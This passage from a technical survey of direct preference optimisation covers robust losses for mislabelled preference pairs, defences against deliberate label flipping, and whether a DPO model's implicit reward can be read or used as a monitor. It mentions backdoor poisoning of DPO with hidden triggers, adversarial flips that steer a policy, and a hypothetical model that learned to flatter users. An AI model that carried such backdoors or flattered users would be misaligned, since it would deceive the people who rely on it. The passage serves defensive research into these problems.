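The method keeps a running average and standard deviation of the reward margins and expresses each pair's margin as a number $z$ of standard deviations above or below the average. A high $z$ counts as evidence that the label is right, a low $z$ as evidence that it is flipped, and a $z$ near zero as evidence of a tie. The loss then combines ordinary DPO for the clean share, DPO with the label reversed for the flipped share, and a penalty that shrinks the margin towards zero for the tied share. When none of the three cases stands out, the method uses plain DPO, as it does for the first 7% of training.

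With the settings used in the main tests, and equal starting weights for the three states, the method would treat a pair one standard deviation below the average margin as 91% flipped, even if its margin is positive. For example, if the average margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, a pair with a margin of 1 agrees with its label, but the method would mostly train on the reverse. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from restraining margins in general rather than from finding wrong labels. Reversing labels does matter, though. When Cho and colleagues removed the flipped state, the average win rate against DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 59.0% to 51.6%.

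One experiment compared PLC-DPO with five other methods in 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark, without adding flipped labels. A reward model judged the answers against those of a model trained with DPO on the same data.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 | Worst of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 41.2% |
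| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 12.7% |

PLC-DPO has the best average, but all of its gain comes from two of the four datasets. It ties with plain DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, whose labels Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean, which suggests that it does little harm there. rDPO ranks second only because of its result on HH-Golden, and its average on the other datasets is about 47%. The rDPO results may also be for a different method, because the paper's list of baselines attributes "rDPO" to work on separating length from quality. On UltraFeedback, ROPO is only about a point behind PLC-DPO. When Cho and colleagues trained each method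 three times on that dataset, PLC-DPO was ahead on two benchmarks and ROPO on the third, all by margins that chance could explain.

PLC-DPO and ROPO both do better against DPO as more labels are flipped. On Nectar, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same labels rose from 50.0% with no added flips to 56.5% at a flip rate of 20% and 72.3% at 30%. ROPO's win rate rose from 25.9% to 56.5% and 69.3% over the same flip rates. ROPO's filtering hurt performance badly on clean labels but worked nearly as well as PLC-DPO's relabelling on corrupted ones. Another test compared Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on flipped labels with DPO trained on the unflipped originals. At a 30% flip rate, PLC-DPO still won 62% of comparisons, though the test used only 80 prompts, so the sampling error is more than 5 points.

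### When the model confirms its own errors

A method that uses the policy's margins to judge the labels can reinforce the policy's errors. If the policy learns a wrong preference early, the method will treat labels that share the error as clean and may reverse the ones that contradict it.

Cho and colleagues looked for signs of this. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a flipped pair had a 73% chance of getting a higher flipped share than an unflipped one, compared with 50% for guessing. Lengthening the plain-DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed this figure, so early mistakes didn't seem to compound. On 8,000 held-out pairs with no added flips, the method and a separate reward model also tended to rate the same labels as doubtful.

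Those results are for flips spread evenly over the data. When the flips fell on what the paper calls hard pairs, the same chance was 29% at a flip rate of 5%, 37% at 10%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. A chance below 50% means the method treats flipped labels as more reliable than unflipped ones. At a 5% flip rate, it gave flipped pairs an average flipped share of 0.07 and the others 0.28, so it reinforced most of the errors and reversed many unflipped labels. The unflipped pairs presumably included some natural mistakes, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Human errors are probably also more common on hard pairs, so this poor result matters more than the good one on random flips. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error.

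*When Human Preferences Flip* takes a different approach and estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. Its loss, FA-DPO, is the negative log of the probability of seeing the recorded label, flips included:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This resembles cDPO but combines the two possibilities inside the logarithm, so a pair that strongly contradicts the model loses nearly all its influence. At a flip probability of 20%, a flipped pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.95 under DPO. If the estimated probability is above one half, the gradient reverses and the pair trains the policy towards the other answer. The paper proves that with accurate flip probabilities and unlimited data, the best policy is the one that clean labels would give.

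A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. The regression uses only the average and the absolute difference of each quantity across the two answers, so swapping the answers doesn't change the estimate. It can capture that labels are unreliable when one answer is much longer than the other, but not that annotators favour the longer answer, because its inputs don't show which answer was labelled as preferred. The loss therefore handles errors that depend on the kind of pair better than it handles a shared bias towards one kind of answer.

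In the experiments, a simulated labeller flipped labels according to features of this sort. With 40% of the labels in HH-Golden flipped, Pythia-1B ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 58.6% after DPO. After FA-DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B won 68.5% of comparisons with its starting policy, compared with 56.1% after DPO. The 98.8% accuracy with so many wrong labels suggests that the flips were easy to predict, and the estimator used length, one of the kinds of feature that determined the flips. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

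### Deliberate flips

All these corrections depend on the assumption that errors follow some rule unrelated to the developer's defences, which fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how much damage any set of flips could do, rather than trying to work out which labels are wrong.

Their method relies on the identity $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$. Flipping a pair adds its margin to the loss, so it adds the gradient of the margin to the gradient of the loss. In a log-linear policy the margin is a straight-line function of the parameters, and its gradient is β times the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. Flipping a pair therefore shifts its gradient by the same vector throughout training:

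$$\text{shift}_i = \beta\,\big[\psi(x_i,y_c) - \psi(x_i,y_r)\big]$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of features that describes an answer. The length of this vector, the pair's impact score, is the same whether or not someone has swapped the labels, so the developer can calculate it before training, even from data that may be corrupted.

Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the remaining $N-K$. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives the highest-ranked ones very small weights. If an attacker flips at most $K$ labels anywhere in the data, the average gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

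$$B_{\text{clean}} + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where δ is the highest score left after trimming and $B_{\text{clean}}$ is the error that comes from discarding good data. For gradient descent that stays within a bounded region, Yang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far the final policy can move, however long training runs.

Trimming can give a weaker guarantee than plain DPO. Suppose an attacker can flip 100 of 1,000 pairs, β = 1, the top 100 scores average 1.5, and the next highest is 1. Without trimming, the attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 100 × 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.15. With trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 100 × 1 / 900 ≈ 0.11, but the limit also adds $B_{\text{clean}}$, which can be as high as 0.25. Trimming therefore improves the guarantee here only if $B_{\text{clean}}$ is below about 0.04, which requires the discarded pairs to have nearly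 the same average gradient as the rest. Yang and colleagues also give a simpler limit that depends only on the scores, but it is never tighter than the corresponding limit for plain DPO.

Trim-K discards the pairs whose answers differ most in their features, and these may be among the most informative. In the Google experiment with simulated labellers, dropping pairs with similar scores helped against accidental errors. Trim-K drops pairs from roughly the other end of the range, so applying both filters would remove the clearest comparisons as well as those with similar scores.

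Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was a log-linear model using 384 text features. They measured its KL divergence from the policy that clean labels would have produced, over sets of 100 candidate answers. When the attacker flipped high-impact pairs, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. Trim-K should remove nearly every flipped pair in this test, so most of the remaining 0.018 probably comes from training without 30% of the data.

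The gain was much smaller against an attacker who chose flips to steer the policy towards a particular target. Yang and colleagues combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, which gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. On three datasets, when attackers flipped 20 to 30% of labels, the combination came closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did. With fewer flips, the defence could do more damage than it prevented. Most real attacks would probably be small, since the hidden-trigger attacks on DPO needed only 0.5% of the data.

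A language model's margin is a nonlinear function of its parameters, so the impact scores change during training. Yang and colleagues ran preliminary tests on small nonlinear policies, but their guarantee covers only the log-linear case.

### What the developer has to know, and whether the gains hold up

| Remedy | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| cDPO and rDPO | The flip rate |
| Dr. DPO | β′, which sets how far to discount labels the policy disputes |
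| PACMR-DPO | A way to reword prompts without changing their meaning, and a confidence threshold |
| The same weighting network, trained on clean labels | A trusted sample that represents the whole dataset |
| PLC-DPO | A policy whose margins are mostly right, and several settings for the correction |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict where annotators go wrong |
| Trim-K | An upper limit on the number of deliberate flips |

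Trim-K's requirement is the hardest to meet, because the developer doesn't know the attacker's budget, $K$. If $K$ is set too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is set too high, the developer throws away good data. A flip rate is easier to estimate, for example by having experts recheck a random sample of labels. But the labels they disagree with will include close calls as well as mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for close calls. Using the full disagreement rate as the flip rate in rDPO would therefore overcorrect.

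All of these comparisons come from teams testing their own method, and their results for the older methods conflict. The next table shows how cDPO and rDPO compared with plain DPO on written answers.

| Study | Data | Flips | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | Film reviews | 40%, random | Worse | Better |
| Qu and colleagues | Summaries and dialogues | 20–40%, random | Worse | Better |
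| *When Human Preferences Flip* | UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 10–40%, by features of the pair | Better | Worse |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | HH-Golden, Pythia-1B | 10–40%, by features of the pair | Better | Better |

The way labels were flipped may explain part of the conflict. rDPO's correction is exact only when every label has the same chance of being reversed, but the simulated labeller in *When Human Preferences Flip* was more likely to reverse some labels than others. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the same labeller rDPO did worse than DPO on one dataset and better on the other.

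Dr. DPO's results vary between studies, even when both flip labels at random. Against DPO trained on equally corrupted labels, it won 70 to 76% of comparisons at flip rates of 20 and 30% in tests by Qu and colleagues, but only 51 to 54% in tests by Cho and colleagues. Both teams trained 7-billion-parameter models for one pass, though with different base models, datasets and judges. Training settings may matter as much as the choice of loss. Like DPO and IPO, these losses behave differently from one another only once the margins have grown, so a correction may have little effect in a short run or at a low learning rate.

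## Does a DPO-trained model still have a reward function that can be read?

A DPO-trained model still has a reward function that can be read, in the sense that anyone with the trained model, its reference model and β can calculate a reward for any answer. This is the usual reply to the second criticism of DPO, that it leaves no separate reward function to inspect. The original DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

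The implicit reward is easy to misread because it measures how much training changed an answer's probability. This change matches the preferences behind the labels only if the model is flexible enough to represent them and training reaches the optimum, and a real language model meets neither condition exactly.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

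$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences because $f(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the weight of every answer to prompt $x$ by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

Every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for some policy $\pi$ (Theorem 1). The theorem holds when $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. In the proof, subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$, the normalising term from DPO's derivation, from any reward function $r$ gives exactly the implicit reward of $r$'s optimal policy. This implicit reward is equivalent to $r$ because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

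Each class contains only one such function. If the implicit rewards of two policies differed by $f(x)$, one policy's probabilities would all be $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ times the other's. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the factor must be 1.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, and β = 1. One reward function scores the answers 2 and 3, and another scores them 7 and 8. Both predict that 73% of people will prefer the second answer, and the optimal policy for either function gives that answer 73% of the time. Subtracting each function's $\log Z(x)$ from its scores gives the same implicit rewards, −0.62 and 0.38. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for models that write one token at a time.

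The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists for every reward function, but not that a given language model can represent that policy or that DPO training will find it. Conversely, every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains. This includes a policy trained on coin-flip labels and one trained with RLHF, whose implicit reward would match the reward model's scores, up to a prompt-dependent term, if reinforcement learning had reached its optimum. We therefore learn very little from the mere fact that a model has an implicit reward. DPO goes further by fitting this reward to the labels.

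### An implicit reward calculated by hand

An answer's implicit reward is calculated by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the policy, subtracting the same sum under the reference model, and multiplying the result by β. The table shows this calculation for two answers to the same prompt, with β = 0.1.

| Answer | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
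|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −120 | −125 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | −118 | −115 | −3 | −0.3 |

The implicit reward margin is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The logistic function converts this to a predicted probability of 69% that a person would prefer A.

The policy is nevertheless about seven times as likely to write B as to write A, because −118 is higher than −120. The reference model was about 22,000 times as likely to write B. Training moved the policy a long way towards A, and the implicit reward measures that change, but it doesn't show which answer the policy is now more likely to write.

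Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine pairs like this one in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model isn't too strongly biased against the better answer, and they add constraints to training so that the policy gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. Their warning about what a positive margin means is sound, but their claim about equivalence seems too strong. If the true reward difference here is 0.8, the optimal RLHF policy will also be seven times as likely to write B, because the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. The researchers accept that RLHF can make the worse answer more likely. DPO's derivation holds whichever answer is more likely under the optimal policy, so the two methods still share an optimum, though it may not be the one a developer wants.

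### What limits the reading

Calculating the reward requires the exact β and reference model. A wrong β scales every margin by the same factor but doesn't change the rankings. The right value can't be recovered from the two models because, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes, multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It would be easy to use the wrong value, since Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarisation. Anyone who applied the default to their summarisation model would calculate a 98% preference probability as 69%.

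Using the wrong reference model is a more serious error because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose an investigator uses a slightly different saved version, which gives A a log-probability of −122 and B −121. The implicit rewards become 0.2 and 0.3, so B now looks better. If a developer publishes only the finished model, outsiders can't do the calculation at all. Developers who run reinforcement learning after DPO, as the Allen Institute does, also need to keep the model from the end of the DPO stage. Otherwise the calculation mixes the effects of both stages.

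Implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable either. The subtracted term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is a kind of average reward for the reference model's answers, weighted toward the best ones. The implicit reward therefore measures an answer against what the reference model would usually have written. Suppose that β = 1 and that true rewards were comparable across prompts. On an easy prompt, every answer the reference model writes is worth 5, so every answer gets an implicit reward of 0. On a hard prompt, half its answers are worth 0 and half are worth 2, and their implicit rewards are −1.43 and 0.57. The answer worth 2 therefore gets a higher implicit reward than the answer worth 5. Sorting a log of conversations by implicit reward therefore wouldn't find the model's worst answers.

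Averages over many answers are just as uninformative about quality. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The average implicit reward over the reference model's answers equals −β times a KL divergence, which is never negative. The average is zero before training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model, however good the answers are. Suppose the reference model chooses between two excellent answers with equal probability, and training shifts the policy to 90% and 10%. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.06 and −0.16, with an average of −0.05.

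Averaging the implicit reward over the policy's answers instead gives $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative and is 0.04 in the same example. If a model had learned to flatter its users, its own answers would therefore have a positive reward on average.

Length matters because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

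Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 on average and β = 0.1. The implicit reward is then 0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 1 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The predicted probability of being preferred to an answer with zero reward is 52% for the short answer and 73% for the long one. Small decreases add up in the same way, so a long answer can also get a very low reward.

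The sum does provide a useful score for each token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 for a management position. The token scores identified both false statements and hardly changed elsewhere.

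This demonstration is encouraging, but it covers only a few examples and doesn't measure how often the method works. Token scores are also less well defined than the total, because many ways of dividing a reward among the tokens lead to the same optimal policy and the same ranking of whole answers. In DPO's division, a token's score also reflects what is likely to follow it, so a low score may mean that the word is bad or that it tends to lead to a bad continuation.

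Finally, an answer's implicit reward is a single number, with no breakdown of what contributed to it. A score of 0.5 could reflect accuracy, politeness, length or any mixture of them.

An explicit reward model shares some of these limits:

| Limit on the implicit reward | Does an explicit reward model share it? |
|---|---|
| It needs the reference model and β | No, the network scores answers on its own |
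| Levels are not comparable across prompts | Yes, as far as the labels determine them |
| The average over the reference model's answers is never positive | No |
| It adds up over tokens | No, it gives one output per answer, though it can learn to favour length |
| It gives no reasons | Yes |

The second row is easy to overlook because a reward model's scores look absolute. But equivalent reward functions fit the labels equally well, so if a reward model gives 4 to an answer about cooking and 1 to an answer about tax, the labels don't show that the cooking answer is better. The absolute levels of the scores come from the network's starting weights, the way it generalises, or a convention. For instance, earlier RLHF work shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero.

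### When the model cannot represent the reward

Theorem 1 allows π to be any policy. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan describes the ideal model this requires as "tabular", meaning the developer could adjust the probability of any answer to any prompt without affecting the others. A real language model has a limited number of parameters, shared by all prompts and answers, so its possible implicit rewards make up only a small part of all possible reward functions.

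Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward $r^*$ lies outside that part. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when none of the answers available to it is correct. With unlimited data, DPO chooses

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\|\, p_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

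Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the model can represent, $p_r$ is the preference probability under reward $r$, and $n$ is how often each pair appears in the data. DPO finds the closest available match to the true preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The frequencies don't matter if the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, but otherwise they can determine which answer ranks highest.

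The example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Any change in θ that makes A more likely makes B less likely, so this model can't represent the true rewards. The table shows how the implicit reward's predictions at β = 10 depend on which pair makes up nearly all the data.

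| | True value | After DPO on mostly A–C pairs | After DPO on mostly A–B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A to C | 73% | 73% | 38% |
| Share preferring B to C | 88% | 27% | 62% |
| Share preferring B to A | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| Average true reward of the policy | – | 0.968 | 1.017 |

With unlimited data and no wrong labels, training on A–C pairs fits those pairs perfectly but makes the policy worse than it was at the start. The implicit reward also gives an 88% probability that people prefer A to B, when most prefer B.

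The last column shows a more serious problem, which is that a good policy can have a misleading implicit reward. The policy there is very close to the one RLHF would choose with an accurate reward model, so it is about as good as this one-parameter policy can be at β = 10. Yet its implicit reward ranks C above A. A separate reward model that can store three numbers could output 1, 2 and 0 regardless of what the policy could express.

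A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, and can probably fit most of the pairs in a typical dataset, so the conflicts should be much milder. The analysis is also most accurate for large β, when the policy stays close to its starting point. Gopalan and colleagues tested a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each training answer an extra adjustable number that DPO can add to its implicit reward. A penalty limits these numbers to changes that wouldn't alter the best RLHF policy. When Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

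That is a large gain, though the extra numbers may help for reasons other than the one the theory gives. AuxDPO also makes the reward harder to read. It fits the labels using the sum of the implicit reward and the extra numbers, which exist only for the training answers. Applying the usual formula to the finished model recovers only the implicit reward.

Reward models can be too limited as well. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give the example of OpenAI's early RLHF work, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. They compare RLHF and DPO assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is. If both have the same limits, the two methods perform equally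 well.

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model trained to favor rewards that use few features has an error of the order of $k \log d / n$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, because the reward loses its simple structure when DPO expresses it through the policy's parameters. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO's error is nearly 30 times as large.

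### When training stops short of the optimum

A model that could represent the right policy may never reach it, because developers stop training early, use dropout or shrink the weights during training (weight decay). *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) treats all of these as constraints on the policy and proves that, under such constraints, DPO and RLHF can arrive at different policies even if RLHF uses the true reward.

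The proof uses a simple case with two equally likely answers per prompt and β = 1. In this case, RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where π* is the optimal policy, while DPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. Both are zero when π equals π*, so the methods agree without constraints. When π can't reach π*, the two divergences penalise errors differently.

Suppose two prompts are equally common. On one, 90% of people prefer the first answer, and on the other, people split evenly. If the policy must give the first answer with the same probability on both prompts, DPO sets that probability to 70%, the average of the two shares. RLHF averages the log-odds instead, which gives 75%. The gap in this example is modest, and the theorem shows only that a gap can exist, not how large it is in a language model.

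Hu and colleagues also ran a small test with three answers, adding the same weight-decay penalty to both methods. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and grew much further apart as it increased. The abstract of *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* is more cautious, stating that such constraints may obscure the link with RLHF. A follow-up, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), traces several of DPO's flaws to the substitution that creates the implicit reward, and proposes a loss that does not need it.

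Early stopping is probably the constraint that matters most when reading the reward. When each pair has a single label, the DPO loss is lowest at infinite margins, so a finite margin depends partly on when the developer stopped training. A margin of 0.8 may mean that 69% of people would prefer the first answer, or that nearly everyone would but training ended before the margin grew large enough to reflect that.

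A separate reward model has the same ambiguity, because developers stop its training early too. But once it is trained, its scores stay the same however far the policy falls short of the optimum. DPO uses a single network as both the policy and the reward model, so any limit on the policy also distorts the reward.

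## How well does the implicit reward judge answers it was not trained on?

The implicit reward usually ranks new answers less accurately than an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. The gap is a few percentage points in some studies and more than ten in others, though the implicit reward does better on some maths and code tests. This matters for using the implicit reward as a monitor, because most answers a monitor scores won't have been in the training data.

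The best-supported explanation is that the implicit reward depends heavily on an answer's exact words, so rewording an answer can change its score even when the meaning stays the same.

### Unfamiliar datasets

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the ranking accuracy of implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same preference pairs. It uses three chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on one dataset at a time. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

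Two of the five settings each changed only one thing, and the implicit reward did worse in both. In one, the models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same dataset as before, but a different language model wrote the answers.

A gap of a few points can still matter when the reward labels new training data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for two more rounds of DPO on new answers, labelled by either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

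The implicit reward doesn't always match an explicit reward model on familiar data. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model even on held-out Reddit summaries, at three model sizes and with four random seeds.

### RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and a separate prompt to suit each answer. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting legal documents, and a chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model should score the answer that fits the prompt highest.

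| Model | Type of reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% | 25% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit (DPO) | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Implicit (DPO) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |

Both DPO models do only slightly better than guessing. A reward that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would score exactly 50% and 25%, since each answer is the right one for one of the four prompts. The implicit rewards may nearly do this. Zhou and Li sum the token scores without correcting for length, and average answer length ranges from 528 tokens in the tersest style to 1,117 in the most verbose. Length could therefore determine much of the ranking, whatever the prompt asks for.

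The benchmark also rewords each prompt twice and checks whether the ranking of the answers stays the same. The ranking stayed the same 58.8% of the time for the Tülu DPO model, close to the 60.4% for the most consistent explicit reward model. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a reward that ignored the prompt would score 100%. The test also doesn't reword the answers, which is the change that seems to give implicit rewards the most trouble.

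Zhou and Li tested existing models instead of training their own, so the models in the table differ in training data as well as type. The comparison between the two Tülu models is the fairest because they share a base model, but differences in training data may still account for part of the 7-point gap between them. The explicit models' scores differ from each other by at least as much. One of them, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0%, though a score that close to guessing may be due to a fault in the test.

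### How one training step changes the score of a new answer

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the gap. The gap is puzzling at first because the two kinds of reward model can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they turn the network's output into a reward.

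A language model converts the text it has read so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation and written $h$. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model reads the prompt and the whole answer, then multiplies the resulting representation by a learned list of weights $u$:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

The implicit reward comes from predicting the answer one token at a time. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, and multiplying that list by the representation of the preceding text determines how likely the token is to come next.

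To keep the mathematics manageable, Razin and colleagues first assume that training changes only these weights and leaves the representations alone. Consider one training step on a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$. In an explicit reward model, the reward of a new answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta g\; h(x',y') \cdot \big[h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big]$$

Here η is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's usual gradient weight. The new answer gains reward if its representation is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Its wording affects the gain only through that representation, so a paraphrase should gain about as much as the original.

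For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r = \eta g \beta^2\, \big[S(y_c) - S(y_r)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_k \sum_l \rho_{k,l}(v)\; h(x',y'_{<k}) \cdot h(x,v_{<l})$$

The sums pair every token of the new answer with every token of the training answer $v$. For each pair of tokens, the product of the two representations measures how similar the preceding texts are. The factor ρ, which lies between −2 and 2, depends on the tokens themselves:

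$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbf{1}[y'_k = v_l] - \pi(y'_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid x', y'_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid x', y'_{<k})\,\pi(t \mid x, v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they are the same, ρ is positive, and the chosen answer's gain carries over between similar contexts. When they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would also fit well in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

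Suppose, for example, that a prompt has four one-token answers, "yes" (40% probability), "no" (30%), "sure" (20%) and "nope" (10%), and that the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". Suppose the explicit model represents each answer by a single number, +1 for the two that agree and −1 for the two that disagree. Leaving out constant factors, one training step changes the rewards as follows.

| Answer | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
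|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | +2 | +0.9 |
| no (rejected) | −2 | −1.1 |
| sure | +2 | −0.1 |
| nope | −2 | −0.1 |

The explicit model now scores "sure" higher than "nope". The implicit rewards of both answers have fallen slightly, because probabilities must add up to one and "yes" gained more probability than "no" lost. Both rewards fell by the same amount, so the step has not changed the difference between them.

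### What Theorem 2 proves

Theorem 2 in the paper by Razin and colleagues extends this example to a full training run. It assumes that the representations stay fixed, every training answer is a single token, both kinds of reward model can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as answers in training.

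Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training pairs perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% at every point in training. Training changes only the weights of tokens that appear as answers in the training data, so the weights of the test tokens stay the same. The two rewards in a test pair therefore remain equal, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half right.

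The explicit model does better if the representations are good enough. Its weights $u$ gradually line up with the maximum-margin separator, which is the weight vector with the smallest norm that scores every chosen training answer at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. This follows from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, a 2017 paper on logistic loss. After enough steps, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that the separator ranks correctly, but the theorem doesn't establish how many pairs that will be.

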